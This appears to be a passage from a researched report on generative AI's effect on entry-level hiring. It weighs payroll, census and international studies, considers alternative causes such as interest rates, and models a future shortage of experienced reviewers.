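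An exposure score applies to a whole occupation, so every market analyst gets the same score, including those who have never used ChatGPT. Payroll records show someone's job title and pay but not how they did the work. A study that combines the two therefore can't show whether anyone used AI, let alone whether they delegated their judgement to it. In some versions of the scores, including the one used in the best-known American study, a language model also rated the tasks that the scores are based on.

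### Young workers in American payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 jobs this age group held in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did elsewhere. This shortfall is the study's headline figure, and only about half of it is an actual fall in jobs.

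Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the same exposed occupations. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% in the whole sample.

The gap among young workers came from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. So far, firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing the people who might be delegating work to language models, which is some evidence against Lifshitz's warning. But departures include resignations, so layoffs could have risen while fewer people chose to leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

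One part of the study comes closer to measuring delegation, using Anthropic's Economic Index to separate automation, where people ask Claude to do whole tasks, from augmentation. Each additional standard deviation in an occupation's share of automation was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The link weakened steadily with age. More augmentation went with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

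This is consistent with models replacing junior work when people hand them whole tasks. But the index also counts simple chores as automation, and the conversations may come from students or retired people rather than employees of the firms in the payroll data.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. To test several other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 18 points less in the most exposed fifth. The table shows how adjusting for other differences between occupations changes that gap.

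| Differences allowed for | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The last figure could be due to chance.

Interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the Stanford group's diagnosis is flawed and that AI is not the most plausible explanation. In the payroll data, however, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates tend to be ones like construction, where AI exposure is low. The gap also kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. The comparison of occupations isn't conclusive, because its measure of rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so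 it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software firms and consultancies.

Over-hiring explains some of the decline but probably not most of it. Early in the pandemic, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020. They then lost about 30 points. The first 13 only brought them back to their earlier position by late 2022, and they lost the other 17 after that. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations made little difference.

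Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because controlling for it halves the gap. Graduates may have fared badly in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, in which case the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. Or AI may be especially good at the written, formal knowledge that degrees teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured.

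The most serious doubt is whether the result applies to the whole country. ADP's clients in the study are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national government survey. The 2-point gap is within the survey's margin of error.

Government employment records also support the payroll study. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Hiring fell immediately, which is hard to attribute to AI because few firms could have reorganised junior work around a chatbot within months. Some may have hired less in anticipation,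 but a cause already under way in 2022 fits the timing better.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They identified firms that had adopted generative AI by looking for job advertisements for people to integrate it into the business, which is better than assuming that every firm with exposed jobs uses AI. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they too found that fewer people were entering junior roles. But a firm that advertises for AI specialists may be restructuring in other ways, and the advertisement doesn't show how its analysts use AI.

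Together, the American studies make it likely that hiring of young people has weakened most in jobs exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, particularly for the continued decline since 2024, but it could explain anywhere from a small part to most of the gap between these jobs and others.

### France, Canada and Sweden

*Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in French hiring. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, by March 2026 permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds were 28% lower than in November 2022 in the most exposed occupations, such as translation and market research, and 7.5% lower in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

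Young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. A company with 100 young employees in the most exposed occupations that used to lose 20 and hire 20 each year would, after these changes, lose about 15.4 and hire about 14.4. Its number of young employees would fall by only about one a year, even though hiring had dropped by more than a quarter.

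This makes it hard to tell whether firms cut hiring because of AI, leaving employees with fewer places to move to, or employees stayed put for other reasons, leaving fewer vacancies to fill. Graduates looking for a first job are worse off in both cases.

The French researchers also had survey data on firms' actual AI use. Firms that reported intensive use did not differ significantly from others in total employment. This is some reassurance for people who already have jobs, but it doesn't rule out a change in who gets hired. DG Trésor concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because adoption is still modest and too little time has passed. AI can increase demand for workers by making them more productive, for instance if cheaper market research persuades small companies to buy it for the first time.

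Statistics Canada reached a less worrying conclusion, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slump would produce that result, but it could also hide a modest effect of AI. In France, hiring fell even in the least exposed jobs, and the difference appeared only when they were compared with more exposed ones.

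Swedish research fits an explanation that includes both AI and the wider economy. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a study in which young people found it increasingly hard to get jobs in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rose. The researchers attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

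A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and the nonprofit RAISE US covers white-collar workers of all ages. Its main result, as described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs but would have about 33.4 million if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

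More than half of the 1.5 million "missing" jobs are therefore jobs that never existed, and the total depends on the assumed growth trend. If growth since 2019 would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year below that trend even without AI, no jobs would be missing. The researchers say the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which matches the payroll study. They also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it.

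Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline in core office industries to late 2022 and attributes it to over-hiring and streamlining as well as automation. AI agents can't have started a decline that began then, though they may be prolonging it.

*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. That purpose gives RAISE US some reason to attribute the figures to AI, so its caution about other causes is more credible.

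The report's evidence on beginners is modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. A share that averaged 20%, for example, would have fallen to roughly 18.4% to 19.4%. In the wider economy, the share hardly changed.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer reviewers later

The decline in junior hiring could leave firms short of experienced people later, even if interest rates caused all of it. Stanford Social Innovation Review points out that entry-level jobs both get work done and train people. A firm that hires fewer juniors because it needs less of their work may also train fewer people without deciding to.

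Suppose a consulting firm has 40 senior reviewers, and four of them retire each year. It hires 40 juniors a year, and one in ten becomes a senior reviewer after six years, which is just enough to replace those who retire. In 2027, the firm halves its intake to 20.

The firm's number of reviewers stays the same for six years, because everyone promoted through 2032 joined before the cut. From 2033, the firm gets two new reviewers a year instead of four, and by the end of 2042 it has 20. If it notices the problem in 2034 and immediately goes back to hiring 40 juniors, the first of them won't become reviewers until 2040. By then the firm has 26 reviewers, 14 fewer than before the cut.

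These numbers are only an illustration, and the rate of one in ten could rise or fall. If the firm trained its 20 juniors better, it might promote one in five and never run short of reviewers. But if juniors delegate so much that they don't learn to judge the work, as experiments on learning with AI suggest they might, only one in twenty may be good enough, and the firm would get one new reviewer a year.

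A firm that runs short of reviewers can hire them from a competitor, but an entire profession can't, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (Harker, 2026) describes AI as cutting the subsidy for this training. For example, if a junior costs $80,000 a year and does routine work worth $70,000, training her costs the firm a net $10,000. If a model can do the same work for $5,000, that net cost rises to $75,000, and a competitor may still hire her once she is trained.

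### Will anyone need the reviewers?

Models may improve faster than the supply of reviewers shrinks. If the firm in the example needs only 20 reviewers by 2042, it will have exactly enough. On some tasks, reviewers already make a good program's results worse, so training more of them for those tasks would waste money and their time. AI can also change a lot in six years. The juniors who started in 2020 did so before ChatGPT existed.

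The need for reviewers could also grow. When analysis gets cheaper, people usually do more of it, and agents produce far more text and code than people used to. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests as before, although the company responded partly by reviewing less.

Employers currently seem to want experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and mentoring. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, though the comparison doesn't show that AI is the reason. But if models can't yet replace experience, it is risky for firms to stop giving it to beginners.

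A firm can't know in 2027 how much review it will need in 2033. If it trains too many people, it wastes some salaries and can stop the next year, but if it trains too few, it may need six years to recover. This is a good argument for keeping a moderate intake of trainees where an undetected error could ruin a client, but a much weaker one for routine work whose accuracy the firm can measure.

### Firms that hire more juniors or change their jobs

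In a spring 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 American executives and senior recruiters, 46% of employers that had at least explored using AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they had reduced it. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* draws on this survey. The percentages come from the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

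The survey doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll records. If five small firms each add two juniors and one bank cuts 50, most of the employers have added juniors, but there are 40 fewer junior jobs. "Entry-level" also covers work with little exposure to AI, such as warehouse jobs, and companies that explore AI may be growing anyway. The survey is still evidence against the idea that adopting AI generally makes firms stop hiring beginners.

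Some firms are changing what junior employees do, as well as how many they employ. The Business-Higher Education Forum's *AI's Impact on Early Talent* quotes an executive at a Fortune 500 company that is expanding some entry-level roles, cutting others and redesigning the rest. The forum also found that a common entry-level job in tax and audit had shifted from routine tasks towards more demanding ones.

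More demanding work could teach juniors judgement sooner if someone helps them with it. The forum reports that 77% of entry-level workers say AI has led employers to expect a higher level of work from them, while they have fewer opportunities to develop their skills. PwC calls the same trend "seniorization", meaning that entry-level jobs come to require things that beginners can't offer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds*). Graduates applying for these jobs then need experience that they used to gain on the job.

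Greathouse (2026) argues in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* that firms which automate junior tasks must replace the learning those tasks provided. One way would be to have a junior price a product herself, compare her answer with the model's, and explain every difference to a senior colleague. This takes longer than forwarding the model's answer, and it also takes the senior colleague's time. None of these surveys followed juniors in redesigned jobs long enough to show whether they became good judges of a model's work.
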